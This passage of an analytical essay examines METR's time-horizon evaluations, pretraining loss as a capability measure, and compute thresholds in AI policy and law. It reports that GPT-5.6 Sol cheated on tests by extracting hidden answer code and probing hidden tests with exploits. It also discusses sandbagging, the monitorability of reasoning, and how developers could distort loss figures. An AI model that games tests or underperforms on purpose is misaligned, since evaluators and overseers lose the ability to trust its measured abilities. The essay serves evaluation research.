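Both calculations are right, because they start from different points. METR's lines run through all its frontier models, and GPT-5 was above the seven-month line. METR's own result implies this, since if that line was below 2 hours 42 minutes in November, it was below two hours in August. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could therefore be above the line, and on trend for its date, despite improving on GPT-5 more slowly than the trend.

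The expected horizon also depends on the choice of trend line. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. An evaluator who had chosen in advance to extrapolate from GPT-5 at the 2025 rate would have expected a horizon of 3 hours 54 minutes, over an hour longer than the one METR measured.

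The wide interval covers all of these projections. It also covers horizons from barely half of GPT-5's to two and a half times as long, so it would have been difficult for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to fail the test. Even if METR knew the trend line exactly, a model's estimate would have to be more than twice the line's value before its whole interval was above the line. The model would then be at least four months ahead of a trend with a four-month doubling time, or nearly eight months ahead of one with a seven-month doubling time.

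The comparison with GPT-5 is probably more reliable than the interval suggests, because the two estimates share most of their errors. When METR removed seven tasks that it thought were faulty, both models' horizons rose by about 28%, so the ratio between them stayed the same. The small gain over GPT-5 was therefore probably real, or at least not caused by the choice of tasks. The gain could still reflect elicitation that suited GPT-5 better.

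METR sent OpenAI a list of questions and published summaries of the answers. According to one summary, the capabilities METR measured were "consistent with trends based on the scaleup of effective training compute." METR used this answer to support the assumption that there was no reason to expect a large jump in GPT-5's ability to sandbag or to tamper with tests. The assumption also rested on OpenAI's statement that it had no particular reason to think the model's reasoning was less monitorable than METR would assume.

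The reasoning seems sound, since the ability to deceive an evaluator probably grows with general ability. If effective compute grew modestly and test scores rose about as much as that growth would predict, a large hidden gain is unlikely. But METR did not verify the claim and says it assumed OpenAI's statements were true. Readers can't check it either, because the published summary contains no compute figure, reference recipe or measure of how well the trend fits. A model could also become better at hiding its abilities without much change in its software scores, for instance if its training happened to reward concealment. OpenAI separately told METR that it had not trained the model in ways that would encourage this.

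METR was mainly looking for a dangerous jump, and its checks did not find one. I would give that result more weight than the words "on trend". The estimate rose to about 5 hours 15 minutes when METR counted successful cheating as legitimate and dropped the faulty tasks, but METR still considered this far from concerning.

### When the measurement fails

By June 2026, how evaluators treated cheating could change a result far more than that. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the Time Horizon 1.1 suite and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In others, it included exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what was in the hidden tests.

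The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, which is about a year and a half of progress at a four-month doubling time. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the same choice had moved the estimate only from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes.

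None of the three ways to score a cheating attempt is clearly right. Scoring it as a failure makes the time horizon too short if the model could have solved the task honestly. Scoring it as a success gives the model credit for finding a flaw in the test. Leaving these attempts out left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

METR did not consider any of the numbers robust, so it relied instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It concluded from these that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research.

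A compute figure would have helped in judging these estimates. The 270-hour estimate would have been hard to believe if OpenAI had shown that Sol took about twice the effective compute of a model with a well-measured horizon. If it had taken fifty times as much, METR would have had reason to distrust the 11.3-hour estimate. METR's published summary lists access to the final checkpoint, a version with safeguards removed and the model's raw reasoning, along with updated answers to a questionnaire, but it doesn't mention effective compute.

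### Circular reasoning

Using a trend to validate a measurement is a problem because the measurement is supposed to test the trend. METR thought it unlikely that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had underperformed on purpose, partly because its results were roughly what METR expected from earlier models' results. If those models had also underperformed, or METR's tools had never brought out their full ability, the trend line would be too low, and a new model that fell short of its full ability by the same proportion would land exactly on it.

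A trend that has held since 2019 is still a good reason to doubt one strange score, and METR had little other evidence about Sol. But when the measurement is that uncertain, the conclusion comes almost entirely from the trend, so plotting Sol at 11.3 hours and then counting it as further evidence that the trend is holding would be a mistake.

The circularity matters most when the evaluator fears a trend break. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR said it could not rule out a break, such as one caused by an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in compute. Its low-risk verdict, including a projection six months ahead, applied only if trends held, so it is less persuasive to someone who fears a break than to someone who already expects trends to continue.

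METR noticed a version of the problem in its own earlier judgment that "incremental development" beyond GPT-5 would be low risk. It had defined incremental as a gain in capability no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5, so its judgment was close to a claim that development is low risk if the gain turns out to be small. METR now thinks such assessments should ideally be defined by inputs, such as calendar time or growth in compute.

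An evaluator could apply the same idea to a single test. The developer would first provide the compute figures, and the evaluator would record an expected score and a range before running the test. A score outside that range would suggest a problem with either the measurement or the trend, and the evaluator couldn't explain it away by switching to a trend line that fits the score better.

This removes only part of the circularity, since the link between compute and scores also comes from earlier models' tests. If every model in the series had underperformed to the same degree, a compute trend would not reveal it either. The trend should be better at revealing a model that underperforms when its predecessors did not.

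The compute multiplier can also make the comparison with the trend circular. If a developer calculates the multiplier from the new model's benchmark scores, a higher score produces a higher effective compute, and the model fits the trend whatever it scores. Calculating the multiplier from small training runs completed before the final model existed avoids this. OpenAI's statement about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could have relied on either kind of multiplier, and it was independent evidence only if the multiplier came from such earlier runs.

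### The trends in late 2026

The trend lines have changed since METR described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as on trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration in four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a machine learning benchmark. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data for each measure and checked how well they predicted the results of later models, mainly over the following six months.

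Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fitted those three best. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves fitted individual measures about as well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain.

The exception was WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted its data best. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at this kind of task. But Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to be confident that the trend didn't change.

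Some breaks from a trend turned out to be the start of a new one. Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that o3 was above the long-run line (p = 0.006) and suggested that progress might have sped up. Epoch AI's results also suggest a speed-up, but they don't show what caused it, because heavier reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more computation per answer all arrived within a few months.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. The exponential trend continued on tasks that a computer can check. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months and says that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. At that pace, the time horizon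 grows about tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the old doubling time of seven months. The same model could therefore be well above the trend line based on the old doubling time and below the line based on the new one.

Tasks that require judgement have no comparable trend line yet. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 and other recent models came out "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year before. But METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain difficult to establish. Until they exist, evaluators can't use even an exact compute figure to predict how well a model should do on these tasks.

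Models' performance on work inside companies also differs from their performance on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal use. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may come from whose completion times are used as the human baseline. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same problems, and METR's task lengths come mostly from people new to the task. The rest of the gap is probably due to real work being messier and harder to check. Naam's comparison is a good reason not to read a time horizon as a forecast of what a model will do in an office, but evaluators can still use the measure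 to compare models on the same tasks.

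## What pretraining loss shows and what it misses

Pretraining loss could stand in for an effective compute figure when an evaluator can't get one. More compute, better data and a better recipe all lower the loss, so it reflects their combined effect. The developer measures it directly on the base model, so nobody has to choose a reference recipe or decide which operations to count.

To calculate the loss, the developer runs the base model on a text and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The developer then takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). If a model gave four successive tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the loss would be about 0.83. More than two-thirds of that comes from the last token, because its probability was so low.

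This average is also called log-perplexity, because perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.83 gives a perplexity of about 2.3, so the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice between 2.3 equally likely tokens.

### OpenAI's loss since GPT-3.5

Developers treated their loss figures as trade secrets until 22 November 2026, when OpenAI published figures for models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and for one unreleased model. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed using loss to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Developers could then agree not to go below a certain loss until they could better understand and monitor their models. Pachocki accepted that the figures would help competitors but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

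He also thinks loss has advantages over benchmarks, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Benchmarks stop being useful once models get nearly everything right, whereas loss can keep falling. A drop in loss might also give early warning of abilities nobody has tested for yet. Because developers know the loss before reinforcement learning starts, they could tell outside evaluators what to expect while the model is still in training.

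OpenAI measured every model's loss on the same held-out code from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two connected straight lines to loss against release date in their analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the later rate, loss falls by about 0.12 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the earlier rate.

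The fit excludes the unreleased model, which seems right. That model has no release date, and models usually exist for some time before release, so plotting it by its evaluation date would have made the recent fall look too steep.

The figure of 7.1 is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR later gave a range of about 4 to 10, depending on how it fits the trend. The series covers 13 models, and at least seven came out before February 2026, so the second line is fitted to at most six. Some of the 13 probably share a base model. For example, GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of 0.904, so they may count as only one measurement of pretraining.

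An evaluator could in principle use the earlier scaling formula to convert the fall in loss into a gain in effective compute, but this requires knowing the irreducible loss, or floor. Pachocki names the unknown floor as one of four problems with his proposal, according to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development.

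The choice of floor makes a huge difference. Loss fell from 0.904 for GPT-4o to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. With the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured, the gain in effective compute would be:

| Assumed floor | Gain in effective compute, GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 18× |
| 0.5 | about 110× |
| 0.6 | about 930× |

The exponent is also a guess here, since it comes from small models and different text. OpenAI could resolve this by publishing the curve it fitted to its own smaller runs. Without that curve, the loss figures show that Astra's base model predicts this code much better than GPT-4o's does, but we can't use them to work out how much extra compute the improvement is equivalent to.

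### Faster progress or delayed progress

The break in February 2026 could mean that pretraining research had sped up. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests a more ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and collected the delayed gains all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described "Spud", a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from the base model behind GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so OpenAI would have had time for a few overlapping scale-ups, using chips it had bought in the meantime.

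gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, but calls it the null hypothesis and criticises METR for leaving it out.

The published figures fit this account quite well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then began to improve with GPT-5.3. Loss fell by an average of about 0.057 a year over the two and a half years from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, which is 2.6 times METR's earlier rate but a little over a third of its later one.

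During the flat period, OpenAI also had a better base model than those used in most of its releases. GPT-4.5, a larger model released in February 2025, had a loss of 0.876, while o3, released two months later, had a loss of 0.902. OpenAI had apparently decided to build its reasoning models on smaller, cheaper base models. Part of the flat stretch therefore reflects its choice of products, and the break looks sharper than the change in its research.

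If gw is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the delayed gains, whereas if research itself has sped up, the fall should continue at the new rate or get faster. The unreleased model, at 0.732, was 0.029 below Astra, so the fall hadn't stopped by November, but a single model is weak evidence either way. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP in place of dates, which would help show how much of the fall came from larger runs.

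### Tokenizers and a small test set

Some of the pattern may also come from how loss is measured. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

The newer tokenizer has a vocabulary about twice as large, so it usually splits a text into fewer, longer tokens. Suppose the old tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and a model has a loss of 0.90 per token, for a total of 900. If the new one splits the file into 900 tokens, an equally good model has the same total loss but a loss of 1.00 per token. The switch could therefore have hidden progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which would make METR's first line too flat and the ratio of 7.1 too high. It can't explain why loss fell so quickly after February 2026, unless OpenAI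 changed tokenizers again. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove the tokenizer's effect.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the whole shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it had little held-out data. Random error is probably the smaller problem, since every model predicted the same text and an odd passage would affect them all.

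A bigger problem is that the text is all code from one company. Raschka gives choosing the share of code in the training mix as an example of the routine work behind pretraining gains. If OpenAI raised that share in 2026, its models' loss on code would have fallen faster than their loss on other text. Patel and Han avoided using loss as a measure in their experiment for the same reason. OpenAI could check for this by publishing a second loss curve for the same models, measured on scientific papers or ordinary prose.

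The choice of text also affects how well loss predicts other scores. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) argues that when training loss and benchmark results are closely linked, the benchmark probably resembles the training data. Loss on OpenAI's code should therefore predict scores on software tasks better than scores on a biology test.

### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic published its own figures on 4 December. Its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called OpenAI's disclosure a valuable contribution and said he was responding in kind. Among the values that 机器之心 lists from his post are:

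| Model | Date | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

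The released models in the table show at most a modest change in the curve's slope, although 机器之心 describes the curve as turning sharply downward in 2026. The released models' loss fell by about 0.02 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview and by 0.02 to 0.03 a year from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2. The unreleased models' loss fell faster, by about 0.05 a year, but there are only three of these models, covering three months.

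METR also found Anthropic's acceleration less clear than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR thinks this may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. This gives some support to gw's account, since a backlog at OpenAI would produce a sharp break at OpenAI but not at Anthropic.

Readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights, because each company used its own text and its own units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Claude 1 has a loss of 0.313 and GPT-6.2 Astra has 0.761, although Astra is a far better model that came out more than three years later.

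The yearly rates of decline aren't comparable, because a drop of 0.01 is a bigger change on Anthropic's scale than on OpenAI's. Percentages are better. From GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's loss fell by 16%, and over nearly the same period, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Fable 5.2, Anthropic's fell by 15%. The two companies may have made similar progress in pretraining overall, with OpenAI's concentrated in the final year. But percentages depend on the unknown floors. If OpenAI's code has a higher floor relative to its loss than Anthropic's text does, the same percentage would represent more progress at OpenAI. It is therefore safest to compare when each curve bends.

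### Where loss and capability diverge

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. 机器之心 reports that he also considers it a much better guide to a model's ability than total training compute, because methods have improved so quickly. But loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning at all, and he compares it with AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index, to show how much this omission matters.

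| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The losses can be compared only between models from the same company. The AECI scores aren't fully comparable between companies either, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal set-up but tested OpenAI's models in the form available to the public.

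Between GPT-4o and o3, AECI rose by 22 points while loss fell by only 0.002. An evaluator who saw only the loss figures would have expected the two models to be nearly identical. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on AECI. A limit that stopped OpenAI at a loss of 0.90 in early 2025 would have prevented it from training GPT-4.5 but not o3, the more capable model.

The same table contains evidence in favour of loss. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both came without the heavy reinforcement learning that produced o1 and o3, and the one with the lower loss scored 10 points higher. Loss seems to predict scores reasonably well when post-training stays about the same. Faisal quotes Kaplan's summary that loss tends to give a lower bound on capabilities but no upper bound. GPT-4.5 shows roughly what a base model with a loss of 0.876 can do without much reinforcement learning, but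 its loss doesn't show how far additional reinforcement learning could have raised the score.

The problem persists in recent models, though the gaps are smaller. Anthropic's unreleased August model had a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but also a slightly lower AECI (175.8 against 177.4). That 1.6-point difference could easily be noise. The mismatch is clearer between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, where AECI rose by 4.7 points while loss fell by only 0.002.

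Loss and capability also sped up at different times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024. In a late 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running collection of posts, the pseudonymous writer argues that this speedup was specific to OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's had a similar one in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. If so, OpenAI's capabilities would have sped up while its loss was almost flat.

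The reverse happened in 2026. OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but neither ECI nor METR's capability index shows a break at that time. Techkoll describes a reason that three METR researchers suggested on 5 December. Loss measures how well a base model predicts one token at a time, whereas most benchmarks let a model write at length before it answers. Models differ in how well they use those extra tokens, and OpenAI's models may have differed in the balance between this ability and next-token prediction.

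For instance, OpenAI's gains in 2024 and 2025 might have come mostly from better use of long reasoning, and its gains in 2026 more from better prediction. The index could then rise steadily while loss stayed flat and then suddenly dropped. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a type of note it reviews less thoroughly than its research reports. The hypothesis fits the table above, since o1 and o3 were the models that learned to reason at length. Testing it would take scores for several generations of models at fixed token budgets. If it is right, scores from models made to answer immediately should show a break in 2026.

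OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, and 机器之心 reports that Kaplan accepts the finding. METR's check for deliberate underperformance in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max relied on reading the model's written reasoning, so a large drop in loss would be a reason to trust the same check less on a newer model. Kaplan replies that better pretraining also improves the models used as monitors.

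An evaluator who has a compute figure may not need loss as an intermediate step. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) predicted benchmark accuracy directly from the training budget. A simple power law fitted the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks and extrapolated well. This method assumes a constant ratio of training tokens to parameters, so it suits a family of models trained with one recipe. Loss is more useful when the recipe has changed and the evaluator doesn't know how.

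### How a developer could distort the number

An evaluator relying on a loss figure has to consider whether the developer could change it. If limits were based on loss, developers would benefit from making it look worse. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan describes several ways to do this without weakening the finished model.

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it towards the end of pretraining, and loss drops noticeably as they do. A developer that changed this final phase could report a higher loss and make up the difference later. It could also add a second training objective alongside next-token prediction, switch to a different kind of objective, or leave the test text in a format the model hasn't seen.

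Kaplan's main concern is that a developer could make a model's pretraining loss look worse and lose almost no business, because customers don't choose models by their pretraining loss. Making a model look worse on a broad capability index is harder. The developer would have to release a weaker product or lie about the results, and an auditor is more likely to catch that lie.

Larsen and colleagues give a cruder example. A company could train a very capable model that gives zero probability to any token containing the letter Z. Since the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, one Z in the test text would make the loss infinite. A milder version would be harder to spot. If 1% of the test tokens were unusual in some way and the model gave each a probability of 10^−20, they would add about 0.46 to the loss, more than three times the total drop in loss from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra.

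Larsen and colleagues think competent auditors could catch most such tricks by reading the training code and the datasets. Auditors could also train the model briefly to bring out abilities the company had hidden. But Larsen and colleagues accept that it may be unclear what counts as cheating. A company might have good technical reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, or to change its tokenizer, and either change could alter the loss.

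No limit exists yet, so developers have little reason to inflate their loss. They might prefer to understate it, since a low figure impresses customers and investors. Even an honest figure can mislead when a model is partway through training. The loss of a checkpoint saved before the learning rate came down would make the base model look weaker than it was about to become. The evaluator should ask when in the training schedule the developer measured the loss.

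### A shared test set

Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could fairly easily build one dataset and evaluate every frontier developer's models on it, so they don't see comparing companies as a serious obstacle. If the third party reported loss per character, differences between tokenizers would matter much less, and the heights of different companies' loss curves would start to be comparable.

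The third party would have to keep the text secret, or developers could train on it, deliberately or by accident. It would also need many kinds of text, since a set of mostly code would favour whichever company trained on the most code. No mixture would be neutral, but publishing separate results for code, scientific writing and ordinary prose would show where each model was strong.

Access is a harder problem, because outside evaluators usually receive a finished model through an API, while measuring loss requires the base model's probabilities for every token of the test text. A developer could run the test while an auditor watches, which would avoid handing over the model. The auditor would still have to confirm that the product was built from the base model being tested.

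Until someone builds such a set, an evaluator can learn most by comparing two models from the same developer. Suppose the developer of the invented model and its successor reports both models' losses at the end of pretraining, measured on the same text with the same tokenizer. If the successor's loss is clearly lower but its test scores are no better, the evaluator has reason to suspect poor elicitation, sandbagging or weaker post-training. If the losses are equal but the successor's scores are much higher, the improvement probably came from post-training, and the evaluator should ask how much reinforcement learning the developer added.

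## Compute thresholds in company policy and law

Companies and governments use compute to decide when a model needs closer attention. Laws set absolute thresholds, which give a developer extra duties once a model's training passes a fixed number of operations. Company policies have mostly used relative thresholds, where the developer tests again once effective compute has grown by some multiple since the last full round of tests.

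An evaluator needs only the model's raw training compute to check an absolute threshold. Checking a relative threshold takes more work because it requires comparing the effective compute of two models, which depends on the compute multiplier.

### Anthropic's fourfold step

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run. It also required them every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. Anthropic planned to track effective compute through measures such as loss on a test set.

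The fourfold step was meant to limit how far a model could overshoot a dangerous level between tests. Anthropic designed its tests to trigger a warning while a model was still about a factor of six in effective compute below the level of concern. A model that narrowly avoided a warning could then quadruple in effective compute before the next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below that level. The step therefore had to be smaller than six, but Anthropic didn't say why it chose four over three or five. The effort of testing probably played a part, since each round involved fine-tuning a half-trained model and could take a long time.

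Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, kept the fourfold step but extended the time limit from three months to six. According to the changelog, the shorter limit had led teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. Anthropic also dropped the sixfold buffer because the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large it should be. This removed the original justification for the fourfold step, since fourfold growth cannot be shown to be safe without knowing how far a model is from a dangerous level.

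Under version 2.1 of its policy, from March 2025, Anthropic ran a full assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. The policy now defined that phrase as either a fourfold gain in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. A model below both limits needed no further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer asked for it. The officer could also set a step smaller than fourfold for a model just short of a dangerous capability.

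Version 3.0, from February 2026, removed the trigger. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and a separate analysis when it releases a "significantly more capable" model, which it doesn't define numerically. In version 3.4, from July 2026, the fourfold figure appears only in the changelog. Anthropic still uses a similar idea, "effective scaleup", in a footnote to its threshold for doubled research speed.

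The new rules have an advantage because a judgement about capability can include gains that effective compute does not reflect. For instance, a fourfold trigger based on loss would probably have missed the improvement from Claude Fable 5 to 5.1, because loss barely changed.

But the new rules also moved the trigger from training to deployment. Anthropic must produce a separate analysis when it releases a much stronger model, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks. A model that is still in training and not yet in use meets neither condition. Anthropic may well test such models anyway, but the policy no longer requires testing at a set point in the training run.

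### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the size of the step

OpenAI's 2023 framework set a smaller step, with tests at every twofold increase in effective compute. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The company said its early-warning tests would include a safety buffer to cover the gap between rounds. Neither company published a calculation to support its number.

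Both have since dropped the multiple. OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release, along with internal agents that substantially advance what its models can do. In its February 2025 version, Google DeepMind promised regular testing, with alert thresholds set low enough that a model should reach them before it becomes dangerous.

The practical difference between the steps depends on how fast effective compute grows. If raw compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve threefold, effective compute grows 12-fold. The time for a step of size k is then

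months = 12 × log(k) / log(12)

The last column of the table shows how each step applies to the invented model's successor, which ends training with 7.5 times the invented model's effective compute. The column is based on the assumptions that the developer's most recent tests were on the invented model and that effective compute rises in proportion to the operations used so far.

| Step | Time to pass at 12-fold a year | Tests due during the successor's run |
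|---|---|---|
| 2× (OpenAI, 2023) | 3.3 months | After about 27% and 53% of the run |
| 4× (Anthropic, 2023–2025) | 6.7 months | After about 53% |
| 6× (Google DeepMind, 2024) | 8.7 months | After about 80% |

At this rate, effective compute grows about 3.5-fold in six months, so Anthropic's later six-month limit would have applied slightly before its fourfold threshold. The original three-month limit would also have applied first unless effective compute grew more than 256-fold a year. The fourfold threshold therefore mattered mostly during a single large training run, when a model can reach several times its predecessor's effective compute within a few months.

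Tests during a run are also the hardest to interpret. Anthropic warned in 2023 that a partly trained model may look weak because it hasn't been fine-tuned yet, or because performance doesn't rise steadily with compute during training. A test at 53% of the successor's run could miss abilities that appear once the developer finishes training the model.

### The EU's presumption at 10^25 FLOP

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". They must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack. A model is in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

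The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these rules. They don't bind providers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or of learning that a model will pass it. Because providers allocate computing power before a large run, the Commission expects them to estimate the total training compute before pretraining starts, so the notice can be due before there is a model to test. The notice must include the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the provider calculated it.

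The total covers more than pretraining. Recital 111 of the Act includes all activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". Reinforcement learning fits that description. The European Commission also treats everything the provider does to a model after the start of the large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle, even after release. The invented model's predecessor took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If its developer later added 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP and the developer would have to give notice, although neither stage reached the threshold on its own.

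A separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose. If a small model is distilled from a large one, the large model's compute counts toward this threshold too, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge.

According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original model is in the systemic-risk class and the company can't be expected to know or estimate its training compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP instead.

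Under this fallback, a developer's secrecy about training compute can leave its customers with more duties. With a 30% addition for reinforcement learning, the invented model's total is 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and a third of that is about 1.0 × 10^25. A company that knew the total could use 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify the model without becoming a provider, but a company that didn't know it would become one, because its limit would be 3.3 × 10^24.

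A provider can contest the presumption but must supply the evidence. The European Commission asks for achieved or forecast benchmark scores and strongly advises adding details such as the parameter count and training methods. It also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. A provider cannot use safeguards as an argument, because a dangerous model with good protections still carries a risk that somebody has to manage. The duties continue to apply while the Commission decides.

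The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models in the class. The EU's threshold is therefore not a strict cutoff, because models on either side of it can be reclassified.

Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the 10^25 threshold in the following months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it hadn't committed to doing so. The Commission can change the number without new legislation, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year.

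### The American threshold at 10^26

American rules have used a threshold ten times higher. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a state bill that also used a compute threshold. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* says the bill would have treated a covered model as a new one if a developer fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 operations.

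California then passed SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Developers of such models must publish information about them and report serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, including publishing and following a safety framework. SB 53 has no equivalent of the EU's two-week notice.

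New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing to changes that brought it close to California's law. The act also sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The table runs the invented model, its predecessor and its successor through all three laws.

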